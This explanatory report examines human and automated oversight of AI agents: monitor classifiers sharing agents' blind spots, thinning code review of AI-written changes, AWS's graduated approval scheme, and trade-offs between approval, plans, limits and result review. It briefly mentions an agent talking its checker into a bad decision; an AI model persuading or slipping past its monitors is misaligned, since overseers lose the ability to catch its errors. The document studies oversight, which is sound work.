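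Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to check their own agents, so the checkers may share some of the agents' blind spots. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, which prevents the agent from talking it into a bad decision but doesn't remove errors the two have in common. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the agent's own mistakes with how often it misses independently seeded ones. In one example, the checker would miss 32.5% of the agent's own mistakes and 10% of the seeded ones.

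### What a flat revert rate can show

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. If a merged change causes trouble, a developer can revert it, which restores the earlier code. Software teams can therefore review a change before deciding to merge it and easily correct that decision afterwards.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company with a mandate to double output. Authored pull requests reached 2.09 times the baseline, and AI came to write about 90% of them. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of developers who reviewed changes grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. The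 company kept up by automating much of the review and letting work bypass its human reviewers, rather than by having people review faster.

Developers merged and reverted about the same shares of pull requests as before. This suggests that failures anyone would notice did not become much more common. If the new code had often crashed the company's website within minutes, somebody would have reverted it whether or not a colleague had reviewed it, and the revert rate would probably have risen.

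The revert rate is much less informative about errors that nobody notices. A revert happens only if a change contains an error, someone finds it, and developers restore the old code instead of writing a further fix. Suppose that at first 5% of changes contain an error, developers find 80% of these errors, and they revert half of the ones they find. The revert rate is 2%. If the error rate doubles to 10% and developers find only 40% of errors but still revert half of those, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an undetected error rises from 1% to 6%. If the number of changes also grows from 1,000 to 3,100, the number of undetected errors rises from 10 to 186.

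These figures are invented, and the opposite is also possible, since the AI may have written sounder code or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. He et al. treat merge and revert rates as coarse measures of quality. They estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, so reverts per pull request fell. The company could tell the explanations apart by asking experienced engineers to examine a random sample of merged changes that nobody had reverted.

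He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, but they did not go through more rounds of review and were no less likely to receive a human review. Reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code, but human review covered less of the work overall.

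The decline in review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of change, and comments on human-written changes became about as sparse as those on AI-written ones. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, although longer changes full of routine code could also explain the drop. AI-written changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely to receive a formal human review than human-written ones. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may explain it.

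Evidence from public software projects is mixed on how closely people review AI agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that teams merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, but that requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments. It interprets the comments as a sign that reviewers engage more with agents' work. However, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. A long discussion under a pull request may therefore involve hardly any people. People may still have checked some of the 61%, since maintainers can read a change without commenting.

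### Amazon's case for fewer, better approvals

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* that if every action needs approval, the number of decisions can overwhelm the reviewers. Approval then becomes a reflex, it says, and liability shifts to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". The document summarises advice AWS gave to the American standards agency NIST, which had asked for comments in January 2026.

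AWS would still have a person make the final decision when an agent is about to change valuable live data, start a financial transaction or send sensitive information outside the organisation. Routine, low-risk actions would go ahead without approval, within limits that ordinary software enforces from outside the agent. In separate guidance on coding agents, AWS recommends requiring approval before changes enter the protected main version of the code.

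Suppose an agent at a refund desk handles 50 disputes a day and takes 100 actions in each, one of which is a payment. A clerk who must approve every action gets 5,000 requests in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than six seconds for each. Approving only the payments leaves more than nine minutes for each. The extra time helps only if the clerk also sees the evidence behind the payment, because the agent may have misread the carrier's record 60 actions earlier.

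AWS proposes giving an agent more autonomy for one type of operation at a time, based on its record. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the results are good, the organisation moves that type of operation from approval beforehand to review afterwards, and perhaps later to no routine review. If problems appear, it brings approval back. AWS proposes a similar progression for agents that process benefit claims, starting with the agent drafting and a person approving everything.

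The evidence for each step is the weak point. If reviewers now approve by reflex, the record will look excellent whether or not the agent performs well. An organisation would need seeded errors or independent second decisions before it could treat agreement as a reason to stop checking.

Accounts of Amazon's practice conflict. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2026 that after a series of outages, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements. It said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice an agent drew from an outdated internal page. If that account is right, requiring human approval of the agent's actions would not have helped, because a person took the action.

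### Four ways to supervise an agent

Developers rarely rely on approvals alone. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used agents regularly. The developers restricted agents in advance, worked out plans with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. Much of this oversight happened before the agent had done anything, whereas earlier research had mostly treated oversight as a reaction to what an agent does.

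The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests are fast, but they cover only situations someone thought of. A change to the refund software could pass every test for late and missing parcels and still fail when an order arrives in two boxes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews show what some well-equipped developers do, but not how common those practices are.

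The table compares the ways in which a person can control an agent. Watching and interrupting can accompany any of them.

| Method | What the person does | Suits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Allows or refuses every step | Short tasks with a few risky steps | Dangerous requests among many harmless ones |
| Approving a plan | Checks the intended steps once | Tasks where the choice of method matters most | Steps the agent adds or gets wrong later |
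| Setting limits in advance | Decides what the agent may do alone, may do with permission, or may never do | Risks that are easy to define, such as payments | Mistakes within the limits |
| Reviewing results | Checks finished work and undoes mistakes | Work under version control | Harm done before the review |

Plan approval interrupts the person once, while there is still time to change direction. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy, and the 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with that. But a plan to "contact the affected customers" can be sensible even if the agent's list of those customers is wrong. The person would need to see the list before the agent sends the messages, so a good plan also marks where the agent must stop for review.

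Limits need no one's attention once they are set. In Anthropic's example, a user lets an agent read a calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation. Limits on single actions can still fail over a whole task. A shop that lets its agent pay up to $50 without approval also needs a limit on the total, because the agent could pay the same customer ten times. Someone has to foresee such cases, and a limit that is too tight brings back the frequent approval requests it was meant to avoid.

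Reviewing results has the fewest drawbacks when mistakes stay contained until someone looks. An agent that writes code on a separate copy can work all night, and a developer can discard the result in the morning. A refund agent can work similarly if it prepares letters and payments during the day and the shop holds them until a clerk has checked them. Customers wait a few hours longer, but every step stays reversible until the shop releases the letters and payments.

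Agents differ in how much of their finished work people need to check, even when they are about equally accurate. *READY or Not* compared AI systems that answered questions about patients' records. This work had higher stakes than refunds but was done after the treatment was over. Without help, two of the systems were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. With a rule that decided which answers to pass on to people, reaching a target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of the first system's answers and 29.6% of the second's. A company that chose between them by accuracy alone would have picked the one that needed about a third more human review.
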